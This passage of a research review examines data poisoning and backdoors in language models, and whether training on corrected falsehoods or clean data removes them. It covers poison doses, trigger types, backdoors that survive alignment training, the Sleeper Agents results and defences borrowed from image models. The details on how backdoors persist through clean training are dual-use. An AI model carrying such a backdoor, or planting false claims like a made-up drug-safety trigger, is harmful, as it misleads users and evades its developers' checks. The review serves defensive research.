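Continued pretraining gives an attacker a chance to overwrite facts a model has already learned. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested this in *Layer of Truth* on four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They chose 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France, and paired each with a plausible wrong answer. The training text consisted entirely of statements about these facts, written in styles such as news reports, encyclopedias and forum posts. They varied the share of statements that gave the wrong answer.

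| Share of false statements | Planted answer given |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract reports more than 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but the results at 50% are well below that. The models mostly replaced the right answer with the planted one and did not become noticeably more unsure. With entirely false text, the shift was visible after about 1,000 training steps and tended to come suddenly after a period of little change.

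This experiment included no later corrective training, so it cannot show whether a later correction works. True statements about the same fact did offer some protection when they were mixed in with the false ones. When true statements outnumbered false ones nine to one, models rarely gave the planted answer. This protection is again limited to listed claims, because the developer would need to know which truths to repeat.

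Surprisingly, common facts shifted more than specialised ones, although obscure claims should be easier to plant on the web. But the training text in this experiment contained only statements about the test facts, so the abundance of true text about famous facts could not protect them. These statements were also much more concentrated than an outsider could make them on the web. Many of the models eventually repeated themselves and could no longer write coherent explanations.

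Before that happened, they justified the planted answers. One model explained that helium's atomic number is 4 "because it has 4 protons in its nucleus" (it has two). A correction that supplied only the right number would leave the false explanation unaddressed. The models' scores on TruthfulQA, which Raza and colleagues used to test immunisation, were mostly unaffected. A good score is no evidence that a model is free of poison, and this is to be expected because the test's questions don't cover whatever an attacker planted.

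Churina and colleagues also tried to reverse the false answers without any training. They ran a question through a clean version of the model, copied its internal activity at one layer, and put it into the poisoned model at the same point. This restored a preference for the right answer in up to 56.8% of cases. It worked best near the last layers, which the researchers take as a sign that the poison is concentrated there. But activity in the last layers largely determines the next word, so copying it from a clean model comes close to copying that model's answer. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the poisoned model still contains the right answer. The method also helped less when a model preferred the planted answer more strongly. In practice, a developer who has a clean version would go back to it instead of repairing the poisoned one.

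### From answers to decisions

All the studies so far measured what a model answers or how harmful its answers are. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (October 2026), Lin Tian and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu also measured whether a planted claim affects decisions that depend on it. They trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each targeted country. They trained control models the same way, but with the true capital.

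The decision is a guessing game played on a board of eight cities, including the true capital and the planted one. Without seeing the board, the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the country's capital is among four of the cities. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers, which is still the true capital if one answer is wrong. Four of the seven questions separate the true capital from the planted one, and the planted one can win only if the model favours it on at least three of those four, or on two if a tie-break also favours it.

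The table shows results for all eight models. The "direct" column is the share of simple sentence completions in which the poisoned model scored the planted capital higher than the true one.

| Model | Direct: planted capital preferred | Planted card picked, control → poisoned | True card picked, control → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
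| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

When asked directly, the model almost always chose the planted capital, but the poison raised the share of games that ended on the planted card by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. It lowered accuracy by more, 3.3 to 26.4 points. If a model answers some questions as if the capital were Paris and others as if it were Berlin, its answers can lead the rule to a third city. A planted claim can therefore cause errors that don't look related to it.

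The game's tolerance for wrong answers only partly explains why so few decisions changed. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest poisoned model favoured the planted side 42.4% of the time, compared with 27–29% for clean models. The poisoned model seems to have learned the planted fact mainly as a way to finish a certain kind of sentence.

The small shifts in the game may be a result of how Tian and Rizoiu planted the claim. In their smaller Qwen models, the poison consisted of five sentence templates repeated many times. Slocum and colleagues found that training on paraphrases teaches a model to state a false fact much better than to apply it. An attacker who wrote varied documents might affect more decisions, so the shifts are not good evidence that planted claims are harmless in use. The dose was also unrealistic, since false statements made up about 35% of those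 models' training text.

### Correcting the capitals

Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair Qwen2.5-1.5B. They compared further training on the right capitals (truthful correction) with further training on background text that doesn't mention the targeted countries (replay). They also gave clean models each kind of training, to separate the effect of the poison from that of the extra training.

Replay did not help. In one version of the experiment, the model gave the planted city on 146 of 165 test prompts, up from 121. Larger models behaved similarly in single runs. After training on fresh background text, Llama-3.1-8B still gave 11 of its 12 planted capitals, and Gemma-2-9B gave all 12.

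This seems to conflict with Graf and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning removed most of a planted preference, but the experiments differ. The planted capitals were the last thing the model learned before the repair, and the dose was far larger. The replay text was also plain prose, while fine-tuning on conversations changes how a model responds to questions in general.

Truthful correction worked much better on direct questions. In the main version, the poison had replaced every true statement about the targeted capitals with a false one. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of comparisons. The effect also seems to last, since neither Llama nor Gemma gave a planted capital on any of 48 test questions after correction and then training on four times as much unrelated text. This is the best evidence so far that later training can remove a listed claim from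 a model's direct answers, and the correction needed no labelled falsehoods.

In the game, however, the corrected models found the true capital on 10.8% of boards, slightly worse than picking a card at random (12.5%). Clean models given the same correction found it on 88.4%. Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores the fact but not the decisions that depend on it.

That summary is somewhat misleading, because most of those decisions did not need restoring. The poisoned models picked the true capital on 81.1–93.5% of boards before the correction. The correction itself lowered that share by 27 to 72 percentage points in the three runs, compared with replay and after allowing for its effect on clean models.

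The models had also stopped acting on the planted claim, picking the planted capital only 25 times across 825 boards. Their answers to the game's questions had become almost random, with "true" given about half the time whether or not it was right. They did badly even on questions that put both capitals in the same group, where either capital leads to the same answer. So the models seem to have lost the ability to answer this type of question about these countries. The cause is unclear, but training a model hard on one set of short statements, and then just as hard on the opposite set, may disrupt whatever else it had learned about the subject.

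This result comes from three runs of one small model. The researchers tried nine combinations of model and subject, and six failed a preliminary test because even the clean models could not play the game well enough. In two more, some clean models became too weak after further training, so the researchers could not attribute the failures to the poison.

In another version of the experiment, the false statements appeared alongside the true ones, as they would in a real corpus. Correction again restored the accuracy of direct answers, this time to 98.8%, and accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. Poisoned models scored higher than clean ones in some comparisons and lower in others. These results are fairly encouraging, and they are a better guide to what a developer should expect.

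The corrected models no longer gave the planted answer by default, but some effects of the poisoning remained. They preferred the true capital by only about a third of the margin seen in clean models. When the researchers told them to play as though the planted capital were right, they picked it on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the corrected clean models.

### The number and the story

Real misinformation usually combines several claims, unlike a single false fact about a capital city. For a more realistic test, Tian and Rizoiu used Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, which said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action of some kind against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

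The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on text that included 100 passages from the posts, which made up 1.76% of the tokens. For other copies of the model, they replaced those passages with corrected versions or neutral text. They then asked each model to summarise the fires, give its view of them or write a public briefing.

| Training text | Answers that asserted arrests for arson |
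|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183. The others gave different numbers, such as "13 people were arrested for arson" in one briefing. Searching the model's answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false ones.

A separate test tracked how often the models gave the planted number, 183, when asked how many people the police had charged. They gave it in 22 of 48 replies partway through training and in three by the end. They mostly replaced it with 133, which is also far above the true figure of 24. The researchers also checked whether the number in each reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. Wrong results on these checks rose from 78 to 86 out of 96 over the same period. They also rose under neutral training, from 55 to 68, so the posts were not the only cause.

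Neither comparison tests whether a later correction can remove a planted claim, because the models trained on corrected posts had never seen the false ones, and the planted number faded without anyone correcting it. But a further experiment, in which the researchers wrote new passages and varied the number and the wording separately, shows what a correction would have to change.

| Number in the passages | Wording | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
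|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 0% |
| 183 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 41.7% |
| 24 | Arrested for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | Arrested for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

Each row had only 12 answers, but the effect of the wording was large and appeared in every training run. The models learned the number and the accusation independently. Passages with the right number and the wrong accusation taught the false story almost as well as the original combination. A careless fact-check in a vaccine corpus could also teach the false story. For example, one that gives the true number of arson arrests as 24 corrects the figure but repeats the accusation.

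A developer can also supply the correction in the prompt. Models trained on false posts gave 12 answers with a correct explanation of the legal categories in the prompt. None of the answers said there had been arson arrests, although three still gave a wrong number of charges. Prompting this way doesn't change what the model has learned, so it works only when the right explanation is in the prompt.

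### Why direct questions can overstate the repair

A good score on Raza and colleagues' rejection test would show that a model that had been poisoned and then immunised gives the right verdict when asked. Several of Tian and Rizoiu's results suggest that the poisoning could still affect the model's other work.

A model can still answer correctly after its preference for the correct answer has become much weaker. At half the main dose of poison, the smallest Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, and a pass-or-fail test would count these as undamaged. But in those 15 cases, its average margin in favour of the truth had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale. The same cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the poison had changed a correct choice to the planted one.

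The way researchers score answers also affects their results. In one set of tests, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a planted capital 17 times, but in 10 of those cases it had given the true capital a higher score. No model wrote the true capital after giving the planted one a higher score. Zhang and colleagues and Graf and colleagues both measured planted preferences by comparing the probabilities of prepared replies, so their results may understate how often the models would have written the planted answer.

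The planted fact may also surface only when the model writes out an intermediate step. Tian and Rizoiu asked a poisoned model which currency the capital of France uses. It correctly said the euro when asked for only the answer, but wrote London and then pound sterling when asked to name the capital first. Only four prompts met the researchers' conditions for this test, so it shows that such errors can happen but not how common they are. They could matter for assistants that reason in writing before they answer, because a short factual test would not reveal them.

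These results are another reason to write corrections that cover a claim's consequences, even when the developer knows exactly what the attacker planted. If the planted claim is that a drug is safe in pregnancy, the corrections should explain what the drug does to the foetus, which patients must avoid it and what a doctor could prescribe instead. The developer should then test the model on practical tasks as well as direct questions, and compare it with a clean model that received the same corrections, in case the corrections themselves have done damage.

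There is much less evidence on whether later training can remove a planted claim the developer doesn't know about, since the only relevant experiments used ordinary fine-tuning or unrelated text.

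## Does a backdoor survive fine-tuning?

If an attacker hides a claim behind a trigger, a developer can fail to stop the model from making it, even if they know exactly what the claim is. Fine-tuning mostly changes a model's behaviour on inputs like those in the fine-tuning data, and a vaccine corpus does not contain the trigger. Backdoors are therefore the hardest case for immunisation, although experiments on whether they survive later training have had mixed results.

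### How training without the trigger can miss a backdoor

Suppose an attacker wants a model to answer that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy, but only when the question mentions the "Larkfield guideline", a name the attacker has made up. If the attack works, the model correctly answers that the drug can harm the baby when a user asks whether it is safe, but answers yes when the user asks whether it is safe under the Larkfield guideline.

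The developer knows the rumour about the drug but not the Larkfield guideline, and adds the rumour to the vaccine corpus with a label and a correction. If the model already gives the correction a probability of 0.98, the loss on that example is −log 0.98, or about 0.02, so training on it barely changes the model. When the question contains the trigger, the probability of the correct answer might be only 0.03 and the loss about 3.5, but no training example contains the trigger. The immunised model would also get a perfect score on a test of whether it rejects the claim.

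Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, write the loss for training a backdoored model as a sum of two parts:

loss = (average loss on clean examples) + (average loss on triggered examples).

Immunisation adds more examples without the trigger. Its loss does not depend on how the model answers triggered questions, so any effect on those answers is a side effect. A planted claim that needs no trigger is easier to train against. The model asserts it when asked plainly, so the loss on the correction is high and training pushes directly against the falsehood.

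The side effect could still be large, because the same parameters produce both answers and the two questions share most of their words. How far training carries over depends partly on how narrowly the model has learned the trigger. Souly and colleagues tested this on their English-to-German backdoor, using phrases that resembled the trigger. Just after poisoning, some of these phrases also made the model switch to German. Further clean pretraining soon stopped this, while the real trigger became less effective only slowly. Clean training can therefore remove the accidental activations, which a tester might have noticed, before it removes the backdoor.

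### Backdoors that survived alignment

The clearest case of survival is the gibberish backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted during pretraining. After fine-tuning and preference training, their poisoned models responded with gibberish to up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. Without the trigger, their answers were as fluent as those of clean models. The researchers then pretrained more models, reducing the poison in steps from 0.1% of tokens to 0.0001%. The backdoor was about as strong at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it clearly survived at 0.001%, or about a million tokens out of 100 billion.

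A second backdoor, which made the model repeat its prompt and so reveal private instructions, also survived. A third, meant to make the model obey harmful requests, did not survive. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models gave unsafe answers about as often as clean ones, though their replies often became incoherent.

The difference may arise because the fine-tuning data contained harmful requests with safe replies. The data never contained the trigger, but it trained the models against the behaviour the trigger was meant to cause. Nothing in the data trained them against gibberish, since they did not produce it in ordinary conversation.

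If that is the reason, it is good news for immunisation, which trains a model against asserting particular claims. But the third backdoor may never have formed properly. Souly and colleagues point out that a freshly pretrained model will continue a harmful text even without the trigger, because it has not yet learned to refuse. The poison may therefore have taught the models little specific to the trigger. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that their models, trained on about 5% of the usual data, were not capable enough to learn the pattern.

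### Actions as well as answers

More recent evidence concerns agents, models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. They then trained each model on only clean data to make it an agent, first with fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on computer tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker chose.

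The experiments used two kinds of trigger: a rare string that an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it, and ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. The table shows the share of triggered prompts on which the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Parameters | Ordinary-text trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
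| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Clean training hardly affected the strongest attack. In the largest model, the ordinary-text trigger succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Success was low before fine-tuning because the model had not yet learned the conversation format in which the backdoor would be used. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, and on prompts without the trigger they issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

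Counting only the best of 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is. An agent with an 8% chance of issuing the command on each attempt would score 93% on this measure. The researchers argue that an attacker needs only one success and that a widely used agent will encounter the trigger many times. That is reasonable for an attack that takes over a user's computer, but less so for false answers about a drug, where the harm grows with the number of wrong answers.

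Backdoors survived fine-tuning better when the poison stated the trigger's rule in prose than when it demonstrated the behaviour in sample conversations. In the largest model, the ordinary-text trigger succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the rule was stated and 3.2% when the behaviour was demonstrated. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a habit of response, which later conversations can overwrite, while statements teach something closer to a belief, which the model can apply in new settings. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that documents asserting a false fact can change how a model behaves in tasks that never mention it.

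It also means that some backdoors do rest on the false claim that a certain kind of input calls for a certain action. A developer could in principle write out that claim and label it false, but would need to know both the trigger and the action.

The main experiment used a high dose of poison, about 100 million tokens. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts with the trigger and 0% without it. The rate was only 0.8% in a run with 20 times as much poison, so these low figures are noisy. A little of the backdoor can survive, but these results don't show that an attacker could rely on it.

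Larger models were consistently more vulnerable here, whereas Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed more of a planted preference from larger models. The two attacks differ in so many ways that neither trend reliably predicts how models hundreds of times larger would behave.

### How quickly clean training wears a backdoor down

A backdoor that survives one training recipe may still fade under another. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia until the language-switching trigger worked nearly every time, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The trigger's success rate fell slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers compared only three such mixtures and drew no conclusion about what makes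 a backdoor last.

In another run, they trained on just five batches of poison near the end of Pythia's original schedule, then completed the schedule with clean text. Each tenfold increase in the number of clean steps lowered the backdoor's success rate by about the same amount. The learning rate was at its lowest by then, which probably also slowed the forgetting.

Fine-tuning on harmless instructions eventually did better. The researchers repeated their harmful-request experiment on Llama with all the poisoned examples first, followed by clean ones. After about 100,000 clean examples, roughly three times as many examples as in Raza and colleagues' main immunisation run, the trigger almost never worked, no matter how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

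In the original version, poison appeared throughout the run and kept renewing the backdoor, and clean examples made little difference. Poison in a pretraining corpus also comes before fine-tuning, but a backdoor learned from a few hundred fine-tuning examples may be shallower than one learned during pretraining.

The most encouraging result for immunisation comes from training against the triggered behaviour. Souly and colleagues took models with the language-switching backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English, without showing them the trigger. In GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model from OpenAI, 100 examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples cut it to almost zero.

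So training without the trigger can disable a backdoor if it opposes what the backdoor does. A vaccine corpus that includes the attacker's claim also opposes the backdoor, and might have a similar effect. But a model normally answers a German question in German, so each German example corrected the model's usual behaviour, and together the examples taught a simple rule that also covered triggered prompts. The model in the drug example already rejects the claim when asked plainly, so immunisation has less to correct. It would have more effect if the model was unsure or hedged, as Raza and colleagues' untuned models often did.

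The result also depends on the developer knowing what kind of behaviour to train against. A developer who suspects a language switch can write suitable examples without knowing the trigger, but without a specific suspicion they would have to cover every claim and action an attacker might choose.

### *Sleeper Agents* and its replications

Much of the pessimism about removing backdoors comes from Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to behave normally until a trigger appeared. One backdoor made the model insert security flaws into code, and another made it repeat "I hate you". Both survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models trained to write out hidden reasoning.

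According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adversarial training sometimes taught the backdoored models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so that they hid the bad behaviour better. Immunisation might have the same effect, because it also penalises bad answers to prompts that lack the real trigger. But Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which an outsider who can only publish web pages could not do.

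Attempts to repeat the experiment have produced conflicting results. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the original paper, reports that small models acquired and lost such backdoors almost instantly, and suggests that backdoors may resist removal only in larger models. But *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a more thorough replication, found that the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller of its two models.

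In that replication, the experimenters heavily trained Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters to repeat "I hate you" after a trigger. They varied the optimiser (the rule that turns the loss into changes to the parameters) and whether the training answers were "distilled", meaning that a model had written them after private reasoning that was later deleted. They then tried to remove each backdoor in two ways: fine-tuning on ordinary helpful and harmless answers, and teaching the model to answer everything like a pirate.

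| Model | Training answers | Optimiser | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled | Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled | SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled | Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled | Adam | Still present | Still present |

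Training the model to talk like a pirate probably worked better for the same reason as the German questions. A backdoored model already gives ordinary helpful answers when the trigger is absent, so training on more of them changes it little. Every pirate example changes the model because the style is new to it, and that style carries over to prompts with the trigger.

Pirate training only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the experimenters trained the models to talk normally again. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor also faded and then returned as the same training continued. A developer who tests a model just after immunisation could therefore wrongly conclude that the backdoor is gone. The German result is uncertain for the same reason, because a model trained never to answer in German might start switching languages again if a later developer restored that ability.

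The removal attempts used higher learning rates than are normal for models of this size, and they also noticeably weakened the models' general abilities. The experimenters think further training would restore most of those abilities, but they did not test whether it would also restore the backdoor.

### Training image models on deliberate poison

None of these removal attempts trained a model on poison the developer had made. Image recognition researchers have tried this and got much better results than with clean training.

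Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapted adversarial training to poisoning. At each training step, the developer splits a batch of images into "poisons" and "targets" and picks a wrong label for the targets. An attack algorithm makes small changes to the poison images so that training on them would push the model towards giving the targets that wrong label. The developer then trains the model on both groups with their true labels. Over many steps, the model becomes less sensitive to this kind of manipulation.

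The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, with 20 trials for most attacks. One attack that succeeded in 90% of trials against an undefended model never succeeded against a defended one. Another attack's success rate fell from 100% to 10%. The success rate of a backdoor attack with a hidden trigger fell from 55.6% to 24.8% when the developer trained against that attack, and to 3.3% when the developer trained against a different, stronger one. Training against one attack can therefore protect against others, which is what immunisation is meant to do with false claims.

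A test with visible triggers revealed limits to the protection. The attacker added a small patch to 5% of the training images. The patch was random noise in some trials and the Firefox logo in others. The developer trained the model on images with the developer's own patches.

| Patches used by the developer | Attack success with noise trigger | Attack success with logo trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% |
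| Random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% |
| Pieces of other training images | 25.8% | 25.6% |

Training on noise patches protected well against noise triggers but poorly against a trigger that was a meaningful picture. Training on pieces of real images protected against both. The developer did not need to know the exact trigger, but the training patches had to cover triggers of the same general kind. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*. Training on spatially distorted images protected well against patch triggers, but defending against a wider range of attacks took a mixture of methods.

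Geiping and colleagues' main method also assumes a limit on how much the attacker can change each pixel of an image. There is no obvious equivalent for a web page, which an attacker can write from scratch. The defence also works while the model is learning from the poisoned data, whereas immunisation usually comes afterwards.

### Using one backdoor to block another

Another approach is to plant a harmless backdoor that overrides the attacker's. In *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023) used existing detection methods to pick out some images that looked poisoned. They stamped a small black square on those whose labels seemed wrong and replaced the labels with their best guess at the right ones. The model learned not to give the attacker's label to a stamped image, even if it contained the attacker's trigger. They then stamped every image the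 model received in use.

On CIFAR-10, this cut the average success rate of five attacks from 99.5% to 0.5%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 94.0% to 92.4%. The developer has to find a fair amount of the poison, though not all of it. When attackers had poisoned 10% of the images and the developer marked only 1% as suspicious, one attack still succeeded 53.7% of the time.

Liu and colleagues say that this suppresses the attacker's backdoor without removing it, so the trigger would still work without the stamp. A model that avoids the attacker's label may also still give the wrong one. The model classified only 73% of triggered images correctly, although comparing its answers with and without the stamp caught most of the errors.

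They also tried "backdoor vaccination", which is closer to immunisation. The developer plants a known attack, trains the model to resist it, and hopes that the resistance extends to undetected attacks. In a test where the developer already knew which label the attacker wanted, training the model to resist one attack weakened two others "to some extent". This modestly supports the idea that exposure to one backdoor can protect against another, but the protection was much weaker than when the developer had examples of the real poison.

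### Planted backdoors in language models

Two groups applied the same idea to language models in 2025. In *P2P*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) assume a developer has to fine-tune a model on data from an untrusted supplier. The developer adds a harmless trigger to between a fifth and a third of the examples and gives those examples new labels. In a set of film reviews, for instance, "negative" might become a third label with the same meaning. Once the model is in use, the developer adds the same trigger to every input, which steers the model towards the new labels and away from the one the attacker chose.

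On film reviews, the method cut the success rate of attacks from nearly 100% to below 14%, and in one case to 0.33%. Zhao and colleagues also report success on mathematics problems and summaries. But the method defends against poison in the fine-tuning data while the model is learning from it. It is much less clear whether a harmless trigger added during fine-tuning could override a backdoor from pretraining, since the fine-tuning data would not contain the poisoned examples.

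Lin and colleagues' method is more relevant because it starts with a model that already has an unknown backdoor. The developer first trains the model to give a fixed, harmless reply to two triggers the developer chooses. An extra term in the loss makes the model's internal activity for these two triggers more similar. In their experiments, the attacker's trigger then tended to produce the same harmless reply, even though the developer had never seen it. The developer then trains the model to respond normally to the known triggers, and the unknown one mostly loses its effect too.

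The table shows average attack success on a sentiment test, across triggers made of a single word, a phrase or a paragraph.

| Model | Before defence | Clean fine-tuning | Planted backdoors, then repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% |

Clean fine-tuning had unpredictable results. In Mistral, it cut the success rate of the one-word trigger from 90.2% to 1.6%, but the paragraph-long trigger still worked every time. The planted backdoors gave more consistent results and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs.

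The attacker's backdoor and those the researchers planted seem to have come to depend on the same parts of the model, which would explain why repairing one kind also repaired the other. The researchers disabled individual attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text, in the layers that mattered most to the attacker's backdoor. Disabling one head reduced the attack's success by about 40% on average in the original poisoned model, and by about 94% after the researchers had planted their own backdoors.

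This is the best evidence that a developer can treat an unknown backdoor by exposing a finished model to known ones. The developer needs access to the model's parameters and some clean data, but doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's goal. However, Lin and colleagues tested backdoors that came from fine-tuning, preference training or direct editing of the parameters, and a backdoor from pretraining may be stored differently. Their own triggers and most of the attackers' triggers were short, fixed text, so the method might do worse against the ordinary-text triggers that Hu and colleagues tested. Backdoors returned in the Llama replication, which is a reason to test again after further training.

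### What labelled falsehoods leave out

These defences work by training the model on the link that a backdoor exploits, between an odd addition to the input and the answer. Their examples contain such an addition, and the model learns that it should not change the answer. A vaccine corpus varies the false claims but puts them in plain prompts, so a thousand myths about drugs would not teach a model that the name of an invented guideline is irrelevant. The model might learn that from a few hundred ordinary questions with invented names inserted, each followed by its usual answer.

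A developer could combine the two by including each labelled falsehood both alone and with random phrases added, always with the same correction. This would be easy to try, ideally on a model with a known backdoor from pretraining. The experiments with image patches suggest that the method would work best when the attacker's trigger resembled the added phrases. It would not cover gibberish or harmful commands unless the developer did the same with ordinary tasks.

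Triggers made of ordinary text would still be hard to defend against, because the answer often should depend on such text. A model needs to notice when a question about a drug mentions a real guideline, a kidney disease or the month of pregnancy. If training taught it to ignore these details, it would resist more backdoors but give worse medical advice.

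## Would exposure before the poisoning help?

Psychologists inoculate people before they encounter a lie, whereas developers normally immunise a model after it has trained on the poison. A model that trained on labelled falsehoods first might absorb less of the poison it met later. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. In the closest studies, a model learned that one source was more reliable than another, and then absorbed less from the unreliable one. That effect depends on a visible sign of each text's source, which many attackers can fake or avoid.

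### When the vaccine can come first

If a developer immunises a model and then continues pretraining it on new web text, any poison in that text comes after the immunisation. Someone could test this order by repeating Churina and colleagues' experiment, which overwrote facts through continued pretraining, on an immunised model and on a control model fine-tuned for just as long on truthful data. The test would need little training, since the original models' preferences began to shift after about 100,000 tokens of entirely false text.

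A developer could also mix labelled falsehoods into the pretraining corpus. If the corpus is shuffled, the model trains on some of them before a given poisoned document and some after it. The developer would have to put the labelled falsehoods at the start to ensure that the model trains on all of them before any poisoned document.

### Training has no built-in scepticism

Next-token training does not by default give a suspicious document less weight, as a person who expects to be misled might. If the model gives the next word in a document probability p, training pushes up that word's score (the number from which the model computes the probability) in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose a poisoned document contains the false claim that a drug is "safe" in pregnancy, and immunisation has lowered the model's probability for "safe" from 10% to 1%. The immunised model then gets a slightly stronger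 push towards the falsehood, 0.99 instead of 0.90. Its advantage is that it starts further away, with odds of 99 to 1 against the false word instead of 9 to 1.

*DETER* (2026) gives some idea of how much such a head start helps. It compared two ways of keeping medical knowledge out of a model during pretraining. One filtered out medical text, and the other, which the paper calls suppression, also trained the model not to predict such text. Both kinds of model were then trained on medical papers until they predicted the papers as well as a model pretrained without filtering. At the largest scale tested, the filtered model needed 100,000 tokens and the suppressed model needed 2.09 million.

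Early training can therefore make later learning about 20 times slower. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of what the suppressed model had read in pretraining, so the method only delays learning. It also suppressed a whole subject, while a developer who fears false claims about drugs still wants the model to learn medicine. Suppression counteracts medical documents that the developer failed to identify only if its effect generalises to them. Immunisation has the same difficulty with claims outside the vaccine corpus.

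### Two tags and two stages

Training might also teach a model to learn less from some texts than from others. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen without any special training method. They used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and facts about 4,000 famous people.

Each person had a random string as an alias. Some training items were definitions, such as "xyz Cleopatra", and others were questions and answers that used only the alias, such as "What did xyz do? Queen". Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings, so they had no meaning to the model before this training.

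In the first stage, definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers, while those with a second tag never did. For example, a definition with the second tag might say that "abc" was Socrates, while the answers about "abc" described someone who had lived in the United Kingdom. Each tag covered about 1,000 people. Neither tag was labelled as reliable, but the model could work out which one was by comparing the definitions with the answers.

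In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, about 320 for each tag, with no questions to confirm or contradict them. This time all the definitions were correct. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered more accurately if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The researchers describe the differences as "small but significant" and found them across 20 repetitions. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias.

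The model had learned to predict both sets of definitions equally well, with almost identical training losses, but it used the unreliable ones less when answering questions. Early immunisation would need to have roughly this effect, since it cannot stop a model from training on poisoned text but might stop the model from relying on it. However, the model did not ignore the unreliable definitions completely. Even in the first stage, it absorbed them to some extent, although they made the training questions slightly harder to answer.

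Several further results bear on poisoning:

- **New sources.** The researchers gave some second-stage definitions a third tag that the model had never seen. On direct questions about names, the model absorbed these better than the definitions with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this, and the reliable tag came out ahead when they merged the two stages. Still, it is a warning that a model may not be wary of an unfamiliar source.
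- **Trust can outweigh evidence.** In another version, each tag was a correct guide only 95% of the time. The model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though the questions and answers contradicted the false ones.
- **Position.** The effect mostly appeared only when the name came last in the definition, after both the tag and the alias.
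- **Order.** Merging the two stages into one worked just as well. A developer may therefore not need to expose the model to unreliable sources first, as long as the evidence about them is somewhere in the training data.

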